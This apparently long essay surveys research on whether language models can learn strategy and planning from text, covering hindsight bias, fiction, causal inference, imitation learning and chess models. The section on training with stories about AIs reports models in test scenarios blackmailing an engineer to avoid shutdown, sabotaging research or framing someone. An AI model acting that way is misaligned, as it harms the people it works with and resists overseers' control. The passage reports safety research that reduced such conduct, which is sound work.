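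They do less to reduce hindsight bias. Investigators know the outcome, and Fischhoff's participants could not set it aside even when he told them to. A commentary printed with the 2003 version of Fischhoff's paper quotes a warning that reviewers who know how an incident ended will simplify the problem people faced at the time. They lose sight of the uncertainty and competing demands, so the right choice looks obvious. The commentator would prefer organisations to study the conditions that make errors likely rather than look for the cause of each past error, but concedes that hindsight can distort both.

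Business plans, military orders, letters and forecasts contain no hindsight if people wrote them before the outcome and didn't revise them afterwards. A model that read the plan before the result would at least get the information in the order the planner did. Tests in which models forecast events after their training cutoff rely on the same principle.

Business plans can also mislead, because people write them to persuade investors and because whether anyone keeps or publishes a plan can depend on how the venture went. The most useful collections are probably those that record every attempt when it begins, such as crowdfunding sites that leave failed campaigns online.

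An outcome is also evidence about a plan only if someone carried out the plan. Halstead discusses a report that American officers had run eight tabletop wargames to test plans for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Ukrainian officials later judged the counteroffensive unsuccessful. Critics of the view that the wargamed plan had failed pointed out that Ukraine had not adopted it. A model given the plan and then the news from the front would wrongly infer that the plan had been tried and had failed.

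Later readers may also mistake an assumption for a finding. The organisers of a 1905 British wargame about sending troops to Belgium assumed that Germany would invade Belgium several months into a war with France, with only about seven corps. Halstead notes that a modern handbook from the UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with anticipating the Schlieffen Plan, though the invasion was part of the scenario. At the time, the game encouraged British officers to believe that they would have months to prepare. According to one historian Halstead cites, it took years to get rid of that belief.

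### Can models tell which accounts to trust?

A careful reader of a founder's memoir expects some flattery and allows for it. A model could plausibly learn to do the same, because pretraining penalises wrong predictions about every kind of document. The model predicts better if it learns that a memoir and a bankruptcy filing describe the same collapse differently. One good way to predict both is to estimate what happened and how each author would present it.

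Pretraining rewards a model for correctly predicting the flattering accounts in memoirs. When someone later asks for a plan, the model may draw on those accounts, even if it also learned that memoirs are unreliable. Similarly, a model may have learned that most new restaurants struggle but still not allow for this when it advises someone on opening one.

There is little direct evidence on whether models discount unreliable accounts of plans. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) bears on the question indirectly. It describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic taught models the contents of Claude's constitution, a document in which the company sets out how its model Claude should behave. Some models learned from text that resembled ordinary documents, and others from the same information rewritten as questions and answers in a chat. The models trained on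 documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that pretraining gets models used to absorbing true information from documents, while training on chats might teach them that the assistant tends to invent answers. If they are right, how readily a model accepts a statement depends partly on the statement's format. Judging by format doesn't involve checking whether the author had a reason to lie, so a confident memoir would easily mislead a model that accepts whatever looks like a document.

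For a more direct test, researchers could train a model on invented accounts of the bold and cautious strategies, attributed to sources that report failures at different rates. The training data would also include a register of every attempt, which would give the model enough information to work out those rates. The strategy it recommended would show whether it had used them.

### What fiction gets wrong, and what it adds

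A novelist decides whether a plan works. *Fiction and the Strategist*, a 2015 essay on the strategy and history blog The Scholar's Stage, argues that this makes novels a dangerous way to learn strategy, because their events serve the needs of the story rather than follow real cause and effect. Its main example is Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child who trains for war in zero-gravity battles, which the US Marine Corps put on its reading list.

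The essay draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky's analysis of how authors create characters who seem cleverer than the authors themselves. Early in *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card shows that a winning team finishes each battle with a ceremony in which four soldiers open the enemy's gate. Ender later has to fight two armies at once. He ignores most of the fighting, sends a few soldiers straight to the gate and wins. Yudkowsky infers that Card chose the seemingly impossible battle first and then invented the ceremony so that Ender could win.

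An author can also choose only problems they know how to solve. Ender tells his soldiers to think of the enemy's gate as "down", so they fly towards it feet first and present a smaller target. The idea is sensible, but Yudkowsky points out that it might be one of twenty that nobody has tried. It works in the novel because Card decided it would. A model that treated novels as evidence would learn that ingenious plans usually succeed, especially when the hero has run out of other options.

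The Scholar's Stage accepts that historians also shape their stories, but argues that the known facts limit how far they can go and that informed readers can spot the distortions. A commenter on the essay complains that accounts of the Hundred Years War dwell on the longbow and neglect the kings' struggle to borrow enough money to fight. The blogger replies that several recent historians have made finance central to their explanations. Both could be right about the text a model reads, since exciting older accounts remain available after better ones come out.

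James Holmes, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, argues in *Want to Be a Good Strategist?* (The National Interest, 2021) that fiction can help people think about strategy even if it can't predict anything. He thinks even whimsical science fiction can teach, and reads *Ender's Game* as a book about staying mentally and physically agile as conditions change. He is stricter about stories that alter the past, which he thinks should change a detail that could plausibly have been different. Asking what would have happened if Japan had rejected the plan to attack Pearl Harbor can teach something about diplomacy and naval war, but imagining Robert E. Lee's army with a shipment of AK-47s in 1864 probably can't.

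Holmes also describes a short story by a naval officer, Dale Rielage, in which a fictional admiral explains how the United States lost a future war in the Pacific. Holmes finds the story's warning about complacency useful, but he rejects Rielage's proposal to bring the most powerful American ships home from Japan to refit and train, because Japan would take it as a sign that its ally was leaving. Holmes could learn from the story while correcting it because he already knew a good deal about the alliance. A model that relied on stories to learn about alliances would have more trouble doing the same.

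A novelist can state what a character wants, believes and fears just before the character acts, whereas a historian often has to guess from letters or later testimony. Fiction could therefore help a model learn how people get from their goals and beliefs to a decision. But the novelist also knows the ending, and may give the character whatever thoughts suit the plot. Novels seem more useful for learning how people reason than for learning which plans work.

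### Training on stories about AIs

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether fiction affects how a model acts in scenarios where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They suspected that a model sometimes took such a scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and misbehaved because science fiction had taught it to expect that of an AI. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

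The researchers trained Claude models on clearly fictional, model-written stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories noticeably reduced misconduct, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on such stories together with a large set of documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

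Training on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included reasons. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests, which lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training conversations also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

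Fiction may have helped for the same reason, since a narrator can explain why a character makes a choice. The researchers wrote many of the stories to include these explanations, with characters who set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. They don't know whether those details were necessary, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

Other researchers have trained small open models on generated documents that explain how an AI should behave and why. This training also changed the models' answers to loosely related questions. All of this work shows changes in behavior, not in strategic skill. For example, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model chose to blackmail someone, but a model that stops choosing blackmail may still be just as able to work out how to make it succeed.

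## Can a model that has only read learn how to act?

Even a complete and honest record would describe what people did, so a model that only learned to predict it would never have tried anything itself and seen what happened. Some researchers have argued that such a model cannot learn what its own actions would cause, however much it reads.

### Why watching is not enough

Judea Pearl made the best-known form of this argument. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divided questions about causes into three levels, a scheme that *Can AI Do Strategy?* extended. The first level is association, or what one observation suggests about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, or what would happen if someone acted, say by doubling the price of toothpaste. The third is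 counterfactuals, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen.

P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred, can differ from the probability of y if someone makes x occur, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)). Pearl holds that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data".

Suppose a shop advertises in half of all weeks. It sells well in 80% of the weeks with adverts and in 20% of the weeks without them. Perhaps the adverts cause the whole difference. Or perhaps the shop advertises only in holiday weeks, when people buy more anyway, and the adverts do nothing. The records would look the same either way, but if the shop started advertising every week, it would sell well in 80% of weeks in the first case and 50% in the second. More records of this kind would make the 80%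 and 20% figures more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Someone who knew about the holidays could do better, as long as the shop also advertised in some ordinary weeks and skipped some holiday weeks. They could compare weeks with and without adverts within each season, then average over the seasons:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is the season. The formula gives the right answer if nothing except the season affects both adverts and sales. The sales data can't confirm that assumption, so it has to come from elsewhere.

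The shopkeeper's memoir might supply the assumption, which makes language models a difficult case for Pearl's argument. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl whether machine learning was still stuck at the level of association. Pearl said it was not, because the models are trained on text, which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which either of two soldiers' shots would kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it explained that the prisoner would have died even if one soldier had held fire.

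Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and expected it to need fresh prompting for an inoculation problem with the same structure. He was judging the chatbots of early 2023, which much stronger models have since replaced. His comparison of a language model to a school pupil has lasted better. The pupil's teachers cannot run experiments and learned what they know from other teachers, who learned it from books, yet the pupil can learn a lot about causes.

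A commenter in the forum discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argued that Pearl had kept his framework and only reinterpreted how people use machine learning so that it fits. That seems right, since anyone who wants to know the effect of an action still needs information about interventions, and people have written down a great deal of it. The philosophers Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, similarly conclude that language models refute Pearl's criticism of AI but do not reduce the value of explicit causal models.

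According to a summary quoted in *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), Pearl has more recently objected that language models read doctors' interpretations of treatments and never see the hospitals' raw data. If the doctors misjudged a treatment, a model would learn their mistake without the figures that could expose it. A model that reads a general's mistaken explanation of a victory would have the same problem.

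### Learning how to experiment

A reader can learn the results of other people's interventions, but a strategist usually faces a situation in which nobody has tried anything yet. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether reading could help even then in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They compared the task to learning science from a textbook about past experiments and then running successful new ones. They concluded that a reader can learn the method of experimenting first and then pursuing the goal.

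The formal argument concerns a system of n variables, X₁ to Xₙ, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable depends on its causes and on some random noise. An action, do(Xᵢ = x), sets one variable to a chosen value. The learner receives records of an expert who deals with many such systems, each with different arrows. In each record the expert acts as follows:

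do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best actions for goal g

The experiments follow the same sequence in every system, so a learner can copy them in a new system and see what happens when it changes each variable. Pearl said that passive observation could not provide this information. The learner then only has to choose the action that best serves the goal, given the results. It has all the information it needs for that choice, so there is no reason in principle why it could not learn to choose well from examples.

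This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that a real neural network would choose well in a system unlike those it trained on. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether one would, using a small network, not a language model, and systems of five variables, A to E. The network could set any variable to 4 or −4. It had five steps to experiment, then had to make a particular variable as high as possible. In training it only learned to predict an expert's actions and took none of its own.

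The researchers trained the network only on systems in which D did not affect E, even indirectly. They then tested it on systems in which E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes that passed through D. In the hardest version, changing D was the best way to raise E, though the training data had no example of this working. The network still earned close to the highest possible reward.

Lampinen and colleagues checked whether the network might have done this with a shortcut, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E, choosing the experiment that had moved E the most and reversing it if E had gone down, or relying on correlations between the variables. They worked out what four such shortcuts would have chosen, and the network's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any shortcut's.

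The network depended on being able to experiment. When the researchers replaced the experiments with a period of watching, in both training and testing, it did much worse, though still better than with no information. Pearl was therefore right about what a learner needs when it makes a decision, but the learner need not have experimented during training.

The result also depended on the variety of the training data. The original data covered 1,277 arrangements of arrows. With 428, the network did less well on new systems, and with 195 it did badly and showed signs of memorising its training data. Even then, it never saw the same example twice, because each arrangement could appear with endlessly different strengths of cause and effect. For the written record, this suggests that a few accounts of unfamiliar kinds of conflict would help more than another thousand accounts of famous battles.

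A further experiment had ten variables, but only five mattered in any one system. A signal told the network which five, and the expert experimented only on those. The network learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen together, testing each relevant one once and ignoring the others. This is a little closer to how scientists work, since they use their knowledge of a subject to decide what to test. But a company with falling sales doesn't start with a list of the things that matter, and making that list may be most of the work. General knowledge from the rest of a model's reading might help with it, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

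### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues next used a game in which the player sees objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the player earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these properties, but isn't told which property matters. The player first gets three trials with a magic wand that can change an object. If the player turns one of several identical squares into a triangle, picks it up and gets a reward, then shape is the property that matters. In the final trial the player has no wand, and each object is unique in a different property, so only the results of the earlier trials show which one to take.

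A network trained only on an expert's play learned this game from images. It could handle new combinations of features and a harder layout in which the player has to change one object to make another unique. During training, the network also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that the hidden property was shape and the chosen object was the only square. Networks that did not have to predict explanations learned much less well.

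Explanations even made up for ambiguous training data. The researchers trained networks on rounds in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so no number of rounds could show which property mattered. Some networks learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others learned to predict ones that mentioned texture or colour. When the researchers later separated the properties, each network consistently chose the object that fitted the explanations it had learned.

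This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn strategy from post-mortems and histories, which consist largely of explanations. An explanation can identify a cause that the events alone leave ambiguous. But the networks in this experiment followed whichever explanation came with their training data. If every account of a successful company attributes its success to the founder's boldness, when the cause was cheap loans, a model that learned the same way would look for bold founders.

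The last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Google DeepMind had trained it only to predict text, with no later fine-tuning, so whatever skill it showed came from reading. The researchers turned the game into written descriptions and gave Chinchilla four worked examples in its prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Only two of the three properties mattered in these examples, and the researchers then tested Chinchilla on a new game in which the third property mattered.

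Chinchilla extended the method to the third property only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they included both. Given such examples, it wrote its own explanations and reasoning as it played. When the examples had neither, it could still sometimes solve new games about the two familiar properties.

These results show what Chinchilla could do with a good prompt, because the researchers tried ten sets of examples for each condition and kept the one that worked best on games about the familiar properties. Chinchilla also only had to choose from short lists of objects and properties. A small change in the examples could make it perform badly. In the main test, the expert always tried colour, then shape, then texture, even after finding the answer. When the expert instead stopped after the first successful trial, Chinchilla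 did far worse in games where texture mattered. None of those examples showed the expert trying texture, or failing more than once. A model that has read few accounts of people who failed repeatedly and kept looking may have a similar weakness.

Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies than models that only read. They also point out that human experts still struggle with confounding, as the long dispute over alcohol and heart disease shows. Their systems were small, allowed few actions and contained no feedback loops like that of a price war, where each firm's price cut leads the other to cut again.

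Experiments in these systems also carried no penalty, and the variables were reset after each one. A shop can come fairly close to these conditions by trying a new price in one town for a month, but a government cannot test an invasion of its neighbour and then undo it. When trials are expensive or irreversible, experimenting first helps much less, and a strategist has to rely more on what earlier cases suggest about causes.

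### Imitating someone who knew more

An expert's record can also mislead a learner when the expert acted on private information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model that reads many such records learns, correctly for those records, that whoever opens a box finds a prize.

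If the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks each box half the time, as the expert did. But once it has picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in every record the person who opened box 1 knew the prize was inside. The true probability is one half, because the model's own pick was a guess and gives no evidence about where the prize is.

In Pearl's notation, the model calculates P(prize | a), the probability of a prize given that the expert chose action a. It should calculate P(prize | do(a)), the probability of a prize if an agent without the expert's knowledge takes the same action. The expert's knowledge is a confounder because it affects both which box the expert opens and whether a prize is inside.

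A longer example shows how hard it can be for a model to escape this. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly careless expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that has learned from the expert's games doesn't know which machine is best in a new game, so it starts by giving each a 20% chance of being the best.

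Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That should lower its estimate of the probability that machine 3 is best to about 8%. But if it treats its own move as though the expert had made it, the move raises the estimate to 60%, and the loss lowers it only to 33%, leaving the model more confident in machine 3 than before it played. Ortega and colleagues report three simulated games of twenty rounds each. A model with this fault settled on the wrong machine in two of them. A model that learned only from the results of its moves, and not from having made them, was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

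More records would not solve the problem, even if they contained every possible sequence of moves and results, because an expert with private knowledge produced all of them. Ortega and colleagues describe a remedy in which the model acts, the expert says what they would have done in the same position, and training adjusts the model to match that answer more closely. This requires an expert who is available to answer, and the researchers considered the problem unsolved for a fixed collection of records.

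A language model that writes plans could make a similar mistake. In most documents where a commander orders an attack from the north, the commander has scouts' reports or some other reason for the order. If a model writes such an order based on little more than a guess, it may continue as though those reports existed. Unlike the build-up of small errors over a long plan, this mistake can appear after a single step.

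The problem almost disappears when the record includes what the expert knew. This is why the results of Ortega and colleagues are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose learner could see the experiments that informed the experts. A record of strategy is safer to imitate when it includes the intelligence reports, the market research and the reasons than when it contains only orders and results. Many memoir writers give their reasons, but they may leave out a tip from a friend or a secret they still have to keep.

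### A program that read the manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) tested whether a program could play the strategy game Civilization II better if it had the official manual. Players of this computer game found cities, develop technologies and fight rivals. The manual offers general advice, such as building cities on grassland or plains with a river running through them. It doesn't cover every position, and some of its advice applies only in certain circumstances.

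The program chose its moves with Monte Carlo search, playing many quick simulated games from the current position and favouring actions that led to higher scores. A neural network picked out the sentence in the manual most relevant to the position and sorted its words into those that described an action, those that described a situation and the rest. The program then used these words to help estimate how good each action was. Nobody labelled the sentences or told the program what they meant. It learned to connect the word "river" with rivers on the map because doing so led to better scores.

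With the manual, the program won over 65% of full-length games against Civilization II's built-in opponent, 34 percentage points more than a similar program without the text. General advice can evidently help a lot when a player would otherwise have to learn everything by trial and error.

But the program learned what the words meant from simulated games, and it could try out a piece of advice many times before acting on it. No such simulator exists for founding a company. Branavan and colleagues showed that text can speed up learning from experience, but they did not show that it can replace experience.

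Current language models are in almost the opposite position. They can understand a manual without playing the game, but they don't usually have thousands of simulated games to test it in. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) gave several models a written playbook for Civilization VI, a later game in the series. The models often didn't follow its advice, and they won only 3 of 23 games. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the games differ and the newer playbook dealt largely with routine, but understanding the advice was clearly not enough for these models to win reliably.

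### Turning documents into behaviour

In all these experiments, the learner either saw demonstrations or had the relevant text in front of it. A model learning from the written record often has neither. For example, a book on negotiation might state a rule that the model reads once in pretraining and has to apply much later, when the book is no longer in its context. The rule is then useful only if training on a description of what to do changes what the model does.

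A model can learn a behaviour by reading about it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot called Pangolin that replies in German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, though the prompt didn't mention the language. This technique is now a routine research tool. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), for instance, gives models different behavioural profiles by training them on invented documents about each profile, mixed with ordinary web text. The reverse can also happen. After training on choices that always favoured the risky option, some models described themselves as risk-seeking.

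The model already knew German and only had to learn when to use it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to carry out an unfamiliar procedure from its description. They generated short programs with invented names that each performed a series of arithmetic operations on a whole number. The model read a program's code during training and later had to work out the program's result for a given number without seeing the code again.

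Models trained only on the code of the test programs did little better than models that had never seen it. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, did better when it trained first on the code of 100 other programs with worked examples of their results, and then on the code of the 100 test programs without examples. It then gave the right result 37% of the time. It seems to have learned in the first stage how code relates to behaviour, which let it work out what new programs do from their code.

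After the first stage, reading one piece of code taught the model about as much as up to 100 worked examples. This matters for strategy, where worked examples are scarce and general advice is plentiful. Ordinary pretraining text may also contain something like the first stage, because it includes both military manuals and accounts of battles, and both pricing textbooks and stories about price wars. That would fit Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents demonstrating a procedure influence many different answers.

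A general rule could correct lopsided examples too. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When most of the worked examples used the same few shifts, as examples on the web tend to, the model did worse with other shifts. Training it on the cipher's code instead made its performance more even across shifts, and training it on both the code and the lopsided examples worked best. Similarly, a statement of how often new restaurants close might partly offset the bias from reading many memoirs by successful restaurateurs.

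There are reasons not to expect too much of this. Answering correctly 37% of the time is poor for a program of a few lines, and the models were more accurate when the code was in the prompt. They learned better from code than from an English description of the same procedure, although the gap was smaller for larger models. The phrasing that introduced the code also had to vary from one program to the next. Advice about strategy comes in English, rarely gives a single correct result, and is often vague, as with "concentrate your forces", which doesn't specify where to do so or when to stop.

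*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also finds that models use information more reliably when it is in the prompt than when they learned it in training, though adding generated text that spells out the implications of the training documents narrows the gap. A model might therefore do better if someone puts the relevant text in its prompt at the right moment than if it has to rely on what it read in training.

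*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a chapter helps. It tested agents, language models that can use software tools, on 87 practical tasks in fields from hydrology to finance. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Experts had written guides for each type of task, sometimes with scripts and templates, and the researchers rejected any guide that gave away an answer. On average across 18 combinations of model and software, the guides raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

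Even after pretraining on a large part of the internet, these models evidently lacked some procedures that they could follow once an expert wrote them down. The guides helped most in natural science, by 28.8 percentage points, and least in mathematics and software engineering, where there is more relevant pretraining text. Short guides helped much more than exhaustive ones, which added only 0.7 points. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the guides hurt performance, for example by prescribing a complicated procedure where a simpler one would have worked.

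Li and colleagues also had three of the systems write their own guides before starting. This lowered their success rates by 8 to 12 points compared with no guide. Some of the guides contained errors stated with confidence, which suggests that the models couldn't simply recall the right procedure and write it out. But the systems failed to open some of their guides, and writing them took effort away from the task, so the result doesn't measure what the models knew.

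All 87 tasks had an automatic test of success. Success in strategy is harder to define, and someone has to decide which cases a guide should draw on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes DS-Agent, a system that extracts advice for new data-science problems from write-ups of past Kaggle competitions. The write-ups are by gold and silver medallists, so survivorship bias could affect the advice.

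Even a good guide needs adapting to the case at hand. *Think with Skills* (2026) compares this to the difference between memorising medicine and treating patients. It trains models to turn guides into a specific plan before they act and rewards them when the plan and its execution succeed, so they learn to use what they read partly by practising.

### Do people learn to plan by copying?

People who doubt that a model can learn to plan from text often assume that humans learn it in some better way. One common view is that reflexes develop into rules of thumb, and then into a general ability to plan, as people find out what gets them what they want. A rival view is that people mostly pick up planning from each other, as a large collection of separate habits. A school-leaver who compares universities seems to be pursuing a long-term goal, but may be doing it because everyone else in the class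 is. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may do so just because they know that people do, without ever having worked out that it was sensible.

The strongest support for this view is that the results of long-term plans arrive too late for people to learn much from them. A cake arrives a week after it is ordered, and a career takes shape decades after someone chooses a degree, with thousands of other actions in between. It is hard to see how a brain could work out which of those actions led to the result. People who copy others don't have to work it out. New founders in Silicon Valley work long hours and ask strangers for help because other founders there do, and these habits spread because people who had them became successful and admired. Over generations, a culture could accumulate habits that make people seem to plan far ahead even if they foresee little.

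If people learn to plan this way, a language model that learns to plan from text is doing something fairly similar, with many more people to copy. The dispute over whether reading can teach a general planning ability would also matter somewhat less, since people might not have one either.

The evidence for this view is mostly introspection, though, and experience still plays a role in it. Habits of planning spread because people acted on them and did well. Text is an imperfect record of which habits worked, since people write down both good and bad ones and often misjudge which led to success. A new founder who copies an older one also finds out within weeks if customers don't want the product, whereas a model gets no such correction during pretraining. Copying also explains familiar plans better than new ones. People have sometimes made good plans for situations that nobody around them had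 faced, and it isn't clear whom they could have copied.

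## Can a model find better plans than those it has read?

A model that learns to predict what people write could end up planning better than any one of them, because it learns from millions of people who know different things and make different mistakes. It is less clear whether the model could also produce a good idea that none of them had.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose eleven advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to accept a takeover offer, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority does better than any one adviser. The probability that at least six of the eleven are right is

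Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k advisers out of eleven. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

If all the advisers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Partial dependence also greatly reduces the gain. If on half of all questions the advisers repeat the answer in a book they have all read, which is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 68% of the time, and no number of advisers can raise that above 80%. A majority can also do worse than a single adviser. If independent advisers are each right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time.

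Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can get this benefit just by imitating people. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The models saw the moves and results, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. The three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

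A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses among possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it has assigned to that move, so it blunders about as often as the players did. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move, which is like letting the players vote. At this setting, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500.

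Zhang and colleagues also proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1, if every source is equally likely to face each position. If k players choose move y in position x with probabilities f₁(y | x) to fₖ(y | x), the imitator chooses it with probability

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Its expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score. The improvement in the experiment came from the vote, mostly in a few positions where it avoided a serious mistake.

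The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from played too much alike. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the games that included stronger players. By the same reasoning, a model would gain less from a thousand strategists who took the same business course than from a thousand who learned in different trades.

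Many people play chess at a 1500 rating, so these models didn't discover anything about the game. The researchers acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Avoiding common blunders would still help a strategist a good deal, since many ventures fail for ordinary reasons such as running out of cash.

### Combining what different people know

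In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models whose sources know different things. They invented a world of fictional people, places and occupations, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer could be the most common one even when most experts were wrong.

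Outside experiments, people who don't know a subject often share a misconception, so a vote gives the wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do very well if people write mostly about what they know. With enough experts, its accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Most people can be wrong about bridges without misleading the model, as long as engineers write most of the text about bridges.

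Writing about strategy meets this condition less well. Anyone can publish an opinion on why a company collapsed, while the executives who know may have promised to keep quiet. The people who write most about strategy also aren't always the best at it.

Making a new plan often means joining facts that no single person knew. For example, one person may know which supplier a rival depends on, while another knows that the supplier is about to close a factory. In the invented world, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. The model could recall the separate facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from common patterns. Training on more varied wordings raised its score to 37%. When the model wrote out the connecting fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

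So a model can have all the parts of a plan and still fail to put them together. Current models routinely write out their reasoning, which should help. But each question in the experiment specified which two facts to connect, and a strategist has to notice that two facts belong together without being prompted.

New combinations are easy to produce. If the written record contained only 1,000 kinds of move, they could form a billion different three-move plans, and nobody would have tried most of them. Nearly all would be useless. Suppose one in a million is good, and a model recognises every good plan but wrongly accepts one bad plan in a thousand. It would accept about a thousand bad plans for every good one. A model that invents plans therefore has to judge them extremely accurately.

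Analogy narrows the search because it starts from a combination that has already worked elsewhere. *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026), a sceptical paper in the *Strategy Science* special issue, counts analogy among the tasks that language models do fairly well. It cites a 2023 study by Webb and colleagues, in which models often equalled or beat people at finding abstract patterns and applying them to new material. The 2026 paper's business example is a financial start-up that copies Apple's app store to attract outside developers.

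Wide reading should help most here. A widely read model might have proposed the fortified lines that Napoleon's critics overlooked at Mantua, since it isn't bound by military fashion. But someone also has to notice where an analogy fails. Developers wrote apps for Apple because millions of people already had its phones, so a start-up without customers that copies Apple's approach may attract no developers. Skill at abstract puzzles, where the pattern does carry over, is only weak evidence that a model can spot such a difference.

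### The case that models repeat the consensus

*Mean Articulation Machines* argues that language models can't produce the most valuable kind of strategy because of how they work. Training makes a model give high probability to statements that occur often in the text it learns from, and its settings usually discard the least probable continuations when it writes. The paper concludes that models are excellent at expressing the typical views in a discussion but very poor at departing from them.

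For strategy this is a serious objection, because a company gains little from a plan that all its rivals have too. The vote that helped the chess models has a related drawback, because the majority will reject an opportunity that only one adviser out of eleven sees. Lowering the temperature also removes rare brilliant moves along with rare blunders.

The paper's main example is Apple's first iPhone, released in 2007. Phone makers believed a phone needed a physical keyboard or a stylus, a removable battery, a simple operating system, a plastic screen and, in an expensive model, a fast 3G connection. Apple went against all five. According to the paper, a model trained on what people had written about phones by then would have recommended the opposite of Apple's choice each time.

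That may be right about the model's first answer. But anyone can list five conventions and consider whether to keep or break each one, which gives only 32 combinations. The hard part was knowing which to break. The example also suffers from survivorship bias, since few people write about phones that broke with convention and failed.

The argument from frequency is weaker than it looks, because a model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. The most common opinion about phone keyboards is a likely continuation of a trade magazine article, but a much less likely continuation of a memo in which an engineer has just explained what is wrong with keyboards. A user can also ask for fifty plans that most experts would reject. The paper argues in response that models asked for originality still mostly rearrange familiar elements, and cites a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett which found that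 models' creative writing tends to converge on the same themes.

Its most concrete evidence comes from a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues. Models could decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is common on the internet, but failed at the same task when the shift was 2 or 8 places. This shows that those models relied on having seen a shift often, where a person would apply a rule, but not that this reliance was unavoidable. Cook and colleagues found that training a later model on the general rule for similar ciphers made its performance more even.

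The paper states that no existing test measures whether a person or a machine can produce a truly new strategy. Its conclusion about such strategies therefore rests mainly on how models work and on their poor results in other tasks, such as causal reasoning. Some of those results are already out of date. For example, the paper describes models as unreliable at unfamiliar proofs, which is no longer true of the best ones.

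### Flight, and the record in 1900

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a causal theory that goes beyond the data, or even contradicts it, and then run experiments to test the theory. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

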